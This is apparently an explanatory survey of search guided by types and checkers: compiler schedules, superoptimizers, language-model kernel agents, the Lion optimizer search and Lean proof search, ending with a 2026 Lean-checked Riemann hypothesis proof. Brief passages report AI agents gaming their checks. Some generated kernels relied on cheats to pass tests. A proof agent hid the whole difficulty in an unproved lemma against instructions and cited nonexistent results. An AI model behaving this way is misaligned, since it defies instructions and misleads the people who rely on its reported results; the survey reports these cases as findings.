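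Suppose a program blurs a 1,000×1,000 image by averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours, then averaging the results vertically in the same way. One schedule finishes the horizontal pass before starting the vertical one, which sends a million intermediate values to memory and back. Another computes each horizontal average when the vertical pass needs it, which avoids the memory traffic but computes nearly every average three times. A third works in 32×32 tiles and keeps the intermediate values in fast memory. Each tile needs 34 rows of horizontal averages, so the program does about 6% extra work on the horizontal pass.

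All three schedules produce the same image because the compiler generates the loops from the algorithm, and the schedule cannot change any pixel's value. A search over schedules therefore never tests a wrong program and can use every trial to look for a faster one.

There are still many schedules to search. For the matrix product above, eight possible tile sizes in each of three dimensions and six loop orders give 3,072 schedules. A second level of tiling with the same choices raises the total to about nine million.

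*TVM* (2018) automated this kind of optimization, which had taken specialists a lot of time, for deep learning on many types of hardware. TVM and its successor Ansor also learn to predict how fast a schedule will run, so they only have to time the promising ones.

*MLIR* (Lattner, Amini and colleagues, 2020) presents a shared framework meant to make such compilers easier to build. In it, a program can pass through several levels of description, from whole tensors down to hardware instructions, each with suitable operations and types. This lets a compiler apply each rewrite at the level where it is easiest to recognize. For example, the equality (PQ)X = P(QX) is obvious when the program consists of matrix products, but very hard to see once the compiler has turned them into nested loops.

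A search over schedules alone can't use that equality. If the programmer wrote (PQ)X, the system will find a fast way to do the 403 million multiplications, but it won't reduce their number.

### Searching for a faster equivalent program

A superoptimizer searches for the fastest program equivalent to a given one, even if that program uses a different formula. Compilers have long contained handwritten rewrite rules for this purpose. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) reports that TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library, contained about 200 such rules in roughly 53,000 lines of code.

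TASO generates its own rules. It enumerates small combinations of tensor operations, runs them on the same random inputs and computes a fingerprint of each output. Two combinations with the same fingerprint become a candidate rule. An automated theorem prover then tries to derive the equality from hand-written properties of the operations, such as A(B + C) = AB + AC. Finding candidates by fingerprint takes little computation, and the prover removes pairs that match only by coincidence. Graf (2022), in a presentation also titled *TASO*, counts 743 rules.

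The order in which an optimizer applies its rules matters because one rewrite can prevent another. In (a × 2) / 2, a compiler might replace a × 2 with a faster bit shift and then fail to cancel the 2s. TASO can backtrack to an earlier version and try another rule.

Equality saturation avoids the problem by keeping every version. The optimizer stores each new expression next to the one it came from, in a graph that groups equivalent expressions. It applies rules until they add nothing new or the graph reaches a size limit, then extracts the version it estimates to be most efficient.

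The graph stays small because different versions share their parts. A product of ten matrices can be bracketed in 4,862 ways. The graph represents them all with 45 groups, one for each run of two or more neighbouring matrices, and 165 multiplications. Tensat applies this technique to tensor programs. Other sets of rules can make the graph grow until it hits the limit, and then the system may miss the best program.

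### Mirage

TASO and Tensat can't invent new GPU kernels, the short programs that run on the graphics processor. They only rearrange operations for which people have already written kernels. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a superoptimizer that can invent kernels because its typed graphs represent the whole GPU, individual thread blocks and individual threads in the same form.

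Many language models divide each row of a matrix by its root mean square and multiply the result by a weight matrix. Existing compilers generally use two kernels for this, and the first writes its output to slow device memory for the second to read. Mirage found a single kernel that does both. Since every number in a row is divided by the same amount, the kernel can multiply first and divide at the end, which lets it compute the sum of squares and the matrix product in one pass over the data. This kernel was 1.9 times as fast as the best existing version on an Nvidia A100 and 1.6 times as fast on an H100.

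Mirage finds such kernels by building graphs one operation at a time. Before it adds an operation, it checks that the shapes match and that the data fits in the memory available at that level. It also uses a logic solver to check whether the partial result could be part of a formula equivalent to the target. If the target is XZ + YZ, computing X + Y may help, because (X + Y)Z is equivalent, but computing XY can't. The solver works on simplified formulas that ignore the differences between elements of the same tensor.

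Wu and colleagues measured how much this pruning saves on the root-mean-square example:

| Maximum operations within a thread block | Search time with pruning | Search time without pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 6 | 16 seconds | 5.5 hours |
| 7 | 22 seconds | over 10 hours |
| 11 | 28 seconds | over 10 hours |

The fast kernel needs 11 operations, so without pruning the search would not have reached it in ten hours.

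The pruning can lose good programs because its rules leave out cancellation, such as xy/y = x. Wu and colleagues left it out because it would make x equal to xy/y for any y. Any y could then be part of a formula for x, so Mirage could never rule anything out.

Mirage must also check that each finished graph is equivalent to the original. It runs both on random inputs, using remainders after division by a prime number instead of ordinary decimals. This avoids rounding errors and makes it rare for different graphs to match by chance. For example, x² and 3x are different functions, but both equal 9 when x = 3. Modulo 227, they agree at only two of the 227 possible inputs, 0 and 3, so one random test misses the difference less than 1% of the time, and two independent tests miss it less than 0.01%.

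Wu and colleagues extended this idea to programs with division and a limited use of exponentials. They proved that enough random tests make the chance of accepting a wrong program arbitrarily small, but the version they evaluated doesn't meet the proof's conditions. The theorem requires repeated tests, and this version runs only one. It also uses the primes 227 and 113, and with 113 as the smaller prime, the theorem covers only formulas with at most three exponential terms. They saw no wrong program pass and planned a stronger check for the final result. As evaluated, Mirage's check never rejects an equivalent program, but it isn't sound, so it could accept a wrong one.

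On six common components of neural networks, Mirage's kernels were 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best alternative on A100 and H100 GPUs. The alternatives included PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, and kernels that experts wrote by hand. Four complete models ran 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as in PyTorch. A search can take up to four hours, but developers need to run it only once, before deployment.

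Some of Mirage's speed-up came from searching over choices that experts had fixed in advance, such as the number of thread blocks. For one kind of attention, the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software launched only 16 thread blocks when it served a single request. An A100 GPU has 108 processors to run them on, so most were idle.

### GPU kernels written by language models

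Mirage can only combine operations that its developers have defined. A language model can write any kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's general language for GPU programming, but it must plan the computation and get every index, memory copy and synchronization point right. Triton, a widely used alternative, lets the programmer describe operations on whole tiles while the compiler manages the individual threads.

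In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) argue that Triton still leaves a model too many details to handle. The group, from Nvidia, built µCUTLASS, a more restricted language, on top of CUTLASS, a library of kernel templates with hundreds of parameters. µCUTLASS exposes only the choices that strongly affect speed, such as tile shapes, number formats and which operations to fuse into one kernel. Its grammar takes about 170 lines, so a model that has never seen the language can learn it from the prompt.

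Most µCUTLASS kernels are 10 to 20 lines long. The compiler converts each kernel into a typed configuration and checks, for instance, whether the GPU supports the requested features and whether the data is correctly aligned in memory. If a check fails, the compiler returns an error message explaining the problem to the language model. Otherwise it generates the C++ code. Rejecting bad kernels this early saves time because testing is slow. In one run with raw code, compiling, running and profiling kernels took 79% of the time, and the language model took the other 21%.

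Hari and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 59 problems from KernelBench, a standard set of GPU programming tasks. Each agent had 40 attempts per problem on an H100. A test program compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's, and a separate review removed kernels that relied on cheats. Including those kernels would have inflated the speed-ups by up to 1.9 times. The table gives the average (geometric mean) speed relative to PyTorch, so 2 means twice as fast.

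| Model | Raw CUDA or CUTLASS | µCUTLASS | µCUTLASS with estimates of the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.69 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | 2.85 | about 2.65 |

With µCUTLASS, GPT-5-mini wrote faster kernels than GPT-5 did in raw code, at a fifth of the price per token. But the benefit of µCUTLASS shrank as the models improved, from 3.2 times for GPT-5-mini to 2.0 times for GPT-5 and 1.4 times for GPT-5.2.

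The restricted language made kernels faster as well as preventing invalid code. In raw code, GPT-5-mini produced correct kernels for 52 of the 59 problems, but 29 of them ran at less than half PyTorch's speed. Access to expert templates alone doesn't explain the difference, since the raw-code agents could use CUTLASS too. The models seem to have used the templates better when they had only a few important choices to make.

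The last column gives an estimate of the shortest time any kernel could take. The matrix product from earlier takes about 8.6 billion arithmetic operations and has to move at least 19 million bytes. A GPU that performs 1,000 trillion operations and moves 3 trillion bytes per second, roughly an H100, needs at least 8.6 microseconds for the arithmetic and 6.3 for the data. It can do both at once, so the limit is the longer time, 8.6 microseconds. If the best kernel takes 9 microseconds, the agent should stop, but if it takes 40, a different approach may be worth trying. When Hari and colleagues replayed their runs with rules that stopped work near the limit or after a long plateau, the runs used 19% to 43% fewer tokens and kept at least 95% of the average speed-up.

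Training a model to write better raw CUDA is an alternative to restricting its language. *CUDA Agent* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct, fast kernels across many practice tasks. Its kernels ran faster than code from PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, on 100% of the problems in the first two levels of KernelBench and 92% in the third. These figures don't measure how much faster the kernels were, and the baseline differs from the one Hari and colleagues used, but they show that a model can write competitive kernels without a restricted language.

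Others have kept raw CUDA and improved the search. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, 2026) uses a tree search to explore several lines of optimization instead of refining a single kernel. With 50 iterations per kernel on an Nvidia DGX Spark desktop, it found 14 kernels faster than PyTorch's standard mode, which runs operations one by one without compiling them together. One kernel in Google's Gemma 4 E2B model was 2.83 times as fast. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes an agent whose tools translate hardware measurements into plain-English advice before the model writes the next version of the code.

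Models may do well on KernelBench partly from memory. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) points out that good optimizations for the operations in language models are widely published, so a model may recall them. It offers a broader benchmark that includes sparse matrices and scientific computing.

### The program search that found Lion

Types can also narrow a search for better ways to train AI models. Training a neural network involves computing a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. An optimizer then uses the gradient to calculate how far to move each weight. Researchers designed most optimizers by hand, including AdamW, the usual choice for large models.

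Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google searched for a better optimization algorithm in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Their candidates were short programs made from 45 mathematical functions on arrays, without loops or conditions. Good programs were extremely rare. The group tried over two million random programs on a small training task, and the best was far worse than AdamW.

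They therefore started with a population of copies of AdamW and let it evolve. At each step, the system picked a good program, changed one statement at random and added the result to the population. Before it trained anything, it ran the new program symbolically, with labels instead of real data, for three purposes:

- It inferred the type and shape of every variable. If they didn't fit together, it discarded the change and tried another until it had a valid program.
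- It computed a fingerprint of how the output depended on the inputs. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the system reused that program's score.
- It marked statements with no effect on the output, which made up about 70% of the code by the end of a search.

In preliminary experiments without the filter, invalid programs swamped the search and it made no progress. The fingerprints saved the most computation. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to evaluate only 20,000 to 30,000. At up to 20 minutes per evaluation, testing 300,000 programs could have taken 100,000 hours on one of Google's TPU chips. An actual search used 100 chips for about 72 hours, or about 7,200 chip-hours.

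The best program contained some odd steps, such as dividing a number by the square root of its own square. This gives 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Chen and colleagues recognized it as the sign function, removed steps that made no difference and arrived at Lion:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

w ← w − η(u + λw)

Here w is a weight, g is its gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the step size, and λ sets how strongly weights are pulled towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. Lion keeps one running average per weight instead of the two AdamW keeps, which cut the number of chips needed to train one image model from 16 to 8.

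An optimizer that passed the type check and scored well on a small task might still fail on real training jobs, which could be more than 10,000 times as large. Many programs improved on the small task while getting worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on tasks ten times as large, and the survivors on tasks a hundred times as large.

Lion raised the accuracy of one image classifier from 75.5% to 77.4% and cut the computation for some image training by up to five times. The evidence for language models is weaker. Models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, predicted text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, another standard optimizer, though they did slightly better on average on language tasks. Chen and colleagues also report that Lion's advantage shrinks with small batches of data, and that its difference from AdamW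 isn't statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) repeats the claim that Lion saves memory and describes its published results as comparable to or better than those of competing optimizers.

### Building language models from typed units

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) applies a typed search to the architecture of language models. A language model is a stack of identical blocks, and the paper's system, Genesys, searches for a better block. AI agents read the research literature, propose a change, write the code and train small models to test it.

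Each block is a tree of units, and all units have the same type. Each unit takes an array X and a collection of extra values Z, and returns an array of the same shape and another collection. Any unit can therefore follow or replace any other, so an agent can swap in a new unit or combine units from two existing designs without a type mismatch. Cheng and colleagues proved that any block built from functions of this type can be written as such a tree.

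The shared type doesn't guarantee that a design makes sense. A language model must predict the next word without seeing it, but a unit that averages over the whole text reveals that word while still returning an array of the right shape. A separate checker therefore runs the code and tests whether later words influence earlier positions. It also checks that gradients reach every parameter and that a short training run is stable.

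Genesys writes a block one unit at a time and keeps each unit that passes. Suppose a block has eight units, and the agent gets each right half the time. If it writes the whole block at once, it needs 256 attempts on average, or 2,048 units. If it keeps each correct unit, it writes 16 on average. Keeping units this way requires a checker that can recognize a good unit before the rest of the block exists.

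Cheng and colleagues gave several versions of the system the same 100 proposals to implement. The last column shows each version's average token use divided by its share of valid designs. The 6% in the bottom row is inferred from the abstract, which reports a gain of about 86 percentage points over direct prompting.

| Version | Valid designs | Average lines of code | Relative token cost per valid design |
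|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 181 | 16 |
| Without unit-by-unit writing | 73% | 75 | 11 |
| Without the checker | 30% | 167 | 10 |
| Direct prompting | about 6% | 49 | about 5 |

The full system produced by far the most valid designs but had the highest token cost per valid design. The direct approach had a low token cost partly because it often wrote trivial networks. The version without the checker wrote code about as long as the full system's, at a lower token cost per valid design. These costs exclude the work of producing the proposals, which is wasted whenever the implementation fails. Genesys searches the literature and reviews each idea before writing any code, so a high success rate is more important for it than for a system that produces ideas with little work.

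Genesys produced 1,162 designs and tested 1,062 of them by training models. It trained about a thousand models with 14 million parameters and only five with 350 million. Over the first 300 designs, the population's average score rose by 4.1%, compared with 2.2% when the system chose designs to build on without seeing test results.

The final designs were about as good as existing ones. At 350 million parameters, the best new design averaged 61.81% on nine benchmarks, against 61.78% for a standard GPT design, and the other four new designs did worse than GPT. Cheng and colleagues emphasize that the new designs won on six of the nine benchmarks, but those wins are spread over all five new designs, and none of them beat the existing designs on every benchmark.

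## Proof assistants as judges of mathematical search

A search for a new proof has no correct answer to compare candidates with, whereas a search for faster code can check each candidate against a slow program that already works. Language models write fluent proofs that may contain one false step, and an expert can need days to find it. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, point out that mistakes in unreviewed steps can spread through a proof, which limits how much of the work people can hand to AI.

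The program that proposes proofs may guess, copy, calculate or write nonsense, because the proof assistant's kernel checks whether the finished proof follows the rules of logic. Nobody has to trust that program or know how it works, and developers can replace it with a better one without changing the kernel.

This arrangement also avoids the main weakness of type constraints on ordinary code, which is that an incomplete constraint can block a good program, as happened in TypeScript. In principle, the proof kernel accepts every complete proof that follows its rules, however strange it looks, but the proposer has to write out every detail, including steps a mathematician would skip.

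### A short proof in Lean

Suppose someone wants to prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n. In Lean, the statement and its proof could look like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n * n + n = 2 * k := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact ⟨0, rfl⟩
  | succ n ih =>
    obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ih
    use k + n + 1
    linarith
```

The first line states the theorem that there is a number k such that n² + n = 2k. The goal is what remains to be proved. Each later line applies a tactic, a command that closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones.

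| Tactic | Goals left afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | n² + n is twice some number |
| `induction n` | (1) 0² + 0 is twice some number; (2) if n² + n is twice some number, so is (n + 1)² + (n + 1) |
| `exact ⟨0, rfl⟩` | Only goal 2 |
| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ih` | Goal 2, with the assumption written as n² + n = 2k |
| `use k + n + 1` | (n + 1)² + (n + 1) = 2(k + n + 1) |
| `linarith` | None |

The last tactic does the arithmetic. The left side equals (n² + n) + 2n + 2, which by assumption equals 2k + 2n + 2.

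Lean also has a tactic named `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. This lets people outline a proof and fill the gaps later, but a finished proof must not contain `sorry`.

Tactics are ordinary programs, and some are complicated enough to contain bugs, but Lean doesn't rely on them being correct. Each tactic builds part of a proof in a much more basic language, and the proof kernel checks the complete proof. In that language, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking types. If a bug made `linarith` produce an invalid step, the kernel would reject it.

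### What a search gains from Lean

A tactic that doesn't work usually fails at once. If a model tries `exact ⟨1, rfl⟩` on the first goal, Lean reports an error because the proof would require 0 to equal 2. The search can then drop that branch without writing the rest of the proof.

Lean does accept some bad steps, though. If the model writes `use k + n` instead of `use k + n + 1`, the goal becomes (n + 1)² + (n + 1) = 2(k + n). The two sides differ by 2, so no proof exists, but Lean reports no error until a later tactic fails. A search can waste a lot of time on such a goal, which is why some systems try to disprove goals as well as prove them.

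When `linarith` fails, Lean's message includes the goal the tactic could not prove. A language model can use this goal to infer that the right side is 2 too small, and change `k + n` to `k + n + 1`.

The largest reduction in search comes from splitting a proof. After `induction`, the two goals are independent, so the search can work on each separately. If a 20-step proof with ten choices at each step splits into two goals of ten steps each, the 10²⁰ candidates of the earlier example shrink to 2 × 10¹⁰, and the search time on the same machine falls from 3,000 years to 20 seconds. Goals aren't always independent, though, since two goals may depend on the same unknown number.

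People divide large projects in the same way. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) discusses the "blueprint" for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The blueprint maps all the statements in the proof and how they depend on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours could pick one statement and prove it. They didn't need to understand the whole proof, because Lean checked that each piece had the form the others required.

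### Expert iteration

Developers can also train the proposer on accepted proofs. OpenAI's 2022 theorem prover, which Polu, Han and colleagues described in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, used expert iteration. The model searched for proofs of a collection of statements, the developers retrained it on the proofs Lean accepted, and the retrained model searched again.

The collection of statements didn't have to include proofs. The model proved the easy statements first, and retraining on those proofs let it prove harder ones. OpenAI reported solving 41.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematical problems that includes some from school olympiads, up from a previous best of 29.3%. With the same amount of computation, expert iteration did much better than search without retraining.

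Like any system that keeps what it accepts, this one depended on a checker that let no false proofs through.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, took this idea much further. It needed far more statements than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind trained a model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced many versions of each problem, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.

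Many translations were wrong, but that did little harm in training. If a problem about positive whole numbers is translated as one about all integers, the new statement may be false. It is still precise, so AlphaProof can learn from disproving it.

AlphaProof's neural network reads Lean's current goals and outputs a set of tactics to try, each with a probability, and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses both to decide what to explore next. The search favours tactics that the network rates highly, but also tries some that it has tried less often.

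The search needs only one successful tactic to prove a goal, but if that tactic leaves three new goals, it has to prove all three, so it scores that branch by the hardest of them. When the search completes a proof or a disproof, reinforcement learning makes the successful tactics more likely and corrects the estimates of the remaining proof length. Shorter proofs earn a higher reward.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it received the problem. A language model generated many variants, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof practised on them. Variants of the theorem above might include "n² + n is even if n is odd" and "n³ − n is divisible by 3". Some variants are easier than the original but need similar ideas, so AlphaProof can learn from them and work towards the original when all its attempts at the original fail.

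People translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem.

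### AlphaProof Nexus

Olympiad problems have known solutions of a few pages. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results from applying AlphaProof Nexus, a framework that combines general language models with Lean, to open research problems.

The user supplies a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit. At the end, a validator checks that the agent hasn't improperly changed the statement and that the proof compiles. The group built four agents:

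| Agent | What it can use besides Lean | Attempts per problem in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 100, with one subagent each |
| B | AlphaProof | 100, with one subagent each |
| C | A shared, ranked store of earlier attempts | 10, with ten subagents each |
| D | AlphaProof and the shared store | 10, with ten subagents each |

Agent A runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple loop. The model reasons about the problem and edits the file, Lean compiles the file, and any error message goes into the next turn. If the proof still contains `sorry` at the end of a round, the model adds a comment recording its findings and starts the next round from there.

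Agent B can send unproved goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that the model's plan contains a false statement.

Agent C borrows its evolutionary search from AlphaEvolve, which needs a score to decide which attempts to build on. Lean can't provide a useful score for unfinished proofs because it rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects an empty one. The group therefore had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A bad rating could waste money but couldn't make the agent accept a false proof, because the ratings only guided the search.

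#### One of the nine solutions

Problem 125 in the online catalogue of Erdős's problems shows how the most elaborate agent, D, worked. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the same for base 4. The problem asks whether the share of numbers up to N that are the sum of a number in A and a number in B stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

Simple counting doesn't settle the question. A has 32 members below 243 (3⁵) and B has 16 below 256 (4⁴), so they form 512 pairs, more than enough to cover all the numbers in that range.

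The agent first changed the file's placeholder answer to "False" and outlined a proof with four goals. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but not the main one. The model assessed this goal as too large and split it. One new lemma was that some power of 3 lies very close to some power of 4, and another was that the sums leave gaps near such places. After four more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

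The sums have a gap just below 243. A has no members between 121 and 243, and B has none between 85 and 256. Any sum below 243 therefore uses a number of at most 121 from A and one of at most 85 from B, so it is at most 206, and none of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. The full proof repeatedly uses near-coincidences like that of 243 and 256 to thin out the set, until the share of sums comes arbitrarily close to zero. The question had been open since 1996.

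#### Results and costs

Agent D attempted all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement at the time, with a limit of 3,000 rounds each, and solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Experts then checked whether each Lean statement matched the original problem. In two cases, the agent's first proof had relied on an ambiguity in the word "density", and the agent solved the problem again after people corrected the statement.

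The group also had Gemini translate 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. Before working on a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition reproduced the first few terms of the sequence. The agent proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers judged both correctly translated and previously unproven.

Agents can also search for a number or formula and its proof together. In one optimization problem, the researchers let the agent change an algorithm's step-size schedule. It found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm converges faster with it than an earlier result had guaranteed. In algebraic geometry, the agent solved two of four open problems, one of which had been unsolved for about 15 years.

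Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in model use, not counting failed attempts. Nine of 353 attempts succeeded, or about one in 39. If every attempt had cost only $300, the total would be nearly $12,000 per solution, and a failed attempt could run much longer than a successful one.

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best unfinished proofs from a sample of failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`, even when instructed not to. In other cases, it left a lemma unproved because it was supposedly a known result in the literature, but no such result existed. A hurried reader might have accepted either kind of proof, but Lean could not, because each still contained an unproved lemma.

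#### The simple agent solved them too

After the main run, the group gave the nine solved problems to the simpler agents. Agent A, which had neither AlphaProof nor a shared store, solved all nine. Agent D cost between a fifth and a half as much as agents A and B on problems 125 and 138, but roughly twice as much on the others in the comparison. Neither AlphaProof alone nor versions of agent A that ran on smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

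The group chose agent D because simple loops were performing poorly on competition benchmarks when it planned the study. It attributes their improvement since then to better language models and the power of Lean's feedback. But the comparison covers only problems that agent D had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the 353 problems agent A would have solved, or whether it would have found solutions that D missed.

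All these agents depend on what people have already formalized. They have succeeded mostly in fields such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, is mature and problems often split into manageable goals. In a field with few formal definitions, an agent may have to build the theory before it can state the problem.

### Formalizing known mathematics

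Much of the work in Lean goes into results that mathematicians already accept. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Mathlib links many of its entries to the Stacks Project, an online textbook of algebraic geometry with thousands of pages, so readers can match the textbook's results with their Lean versions.

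The Carleson project formalized a theorem on when a sum of waves converges to the function it represents. It was completed in August 2025, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. In 2026 a team that included Maryna Viazovska announced a formal version of her proof solving the sphere packing problem in eight dimensions.

In such projects the main argument is known, and the search is for a way to express it in Lean. AI has made this much quicker. Besides giving certainty about the proof, the projects add definitions and lemmas to the library that later searches can reuse.

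### The Riemann hypothesis

A striking use of Lean as a judge came in November 2026 and involved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s greater than 1 and can be extended to all complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If it is true, the primes stay very close to their expected distribution.

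On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It covered the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. In August, Anthropic had reported a smaller result on the zeros of the zeta function, a by-product of asking Claude to resolve the hypothesis.

Alpöge published no paper, only Lean code, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A written version would have run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Human referees would have needed years to check it.

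The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof of the original hypothesis in a statement endorsed by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. The statement answers four questions that Buzzard had posted eight days before Alpöge's release, on how to judge a claim that "the proof is checked in Lean":

| Question | How people checked |
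|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already examined it as part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's proof kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

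Well before the proof existed, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib. It states that every complex number s where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, excluding s = 1 and the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A mathematician can check the few lines of this statement without reading any of the 17 million lines of the proof.

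*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks. The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, a checker written separately in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. An older version of con-leche stopped without a verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof.

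Sutherland also listed the axioms the theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. A hidden `sorry` or an assumption the author had added would have appeared in that list. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and got the same result.

Several checkers are safer than one because they are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The con-leche checker also comes with a proof that, assuming standard set theory, it never accepts a proof of a false statement. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how its developer set out to build a checker with such a proof after AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026.

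### From 17 million lines to 76,000

A search for a readable proof can start from a correct one that nobody can read, just as a search for a faster program can start from a correct but slow one. The theorems stay fixed, and Lean rejects any rewrite that no longer proves them.

ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a community project that removed code the final theorems didn't depend on. This could cut the length by only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the whole. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked.

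On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released *grh-lean*, which proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Claude wrote all the Lean code under human direction. According to ITHome, Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify across file boundaries, and then repackaged the result. Some parts needed new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine.

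Rubinstein's group tested the compact version with Lean's kernel and five other checkers. All six accepted it, and a comparison tool confirmed that the theorems hadn't changed. Sernau's team could therefore replace more than 99% of the code without asking mathematicians to review the proof again.

### A certified proof that people don't yet understand

Lean verified that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms, but this doesn't show who found the argument, how many attempts failed first, or why the argument works.

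On the first point, people have to rely on Alpöge's account. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he chose the general direction and that Claude then worked out technical steps in areas he had not fully mastered. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a *Quanta Magazine* report of months of repeated work guided by an expert. The Lean files would look the same if a model had instead solved the problem on request.

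Mathematicians are now trying to recover the ideas. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an outline by Rubinstein that explains the argument in 15 steps and connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea, in its simplest form, is that a whole number divisible by 1,000 but strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof constructs far more complicated objects that must meet similar conditions on divisibility and size, and obtains the exponent 1/2 from the conflict between those conditions.

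A full explanation will take longer. Rubinstein's working draft of 22 November has 265 pages and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none outright. Other groups have posted expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI wrote much of them and nobody has independently reviewed them in full. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told reporters he was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

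A rival proof, posted on the same day as Alpöge's release, had no formal check. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo wrote by hand in ordinary mathematical language. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Experts who understand the argument are needed to settle whether such problems are real and whether the author can repair them.

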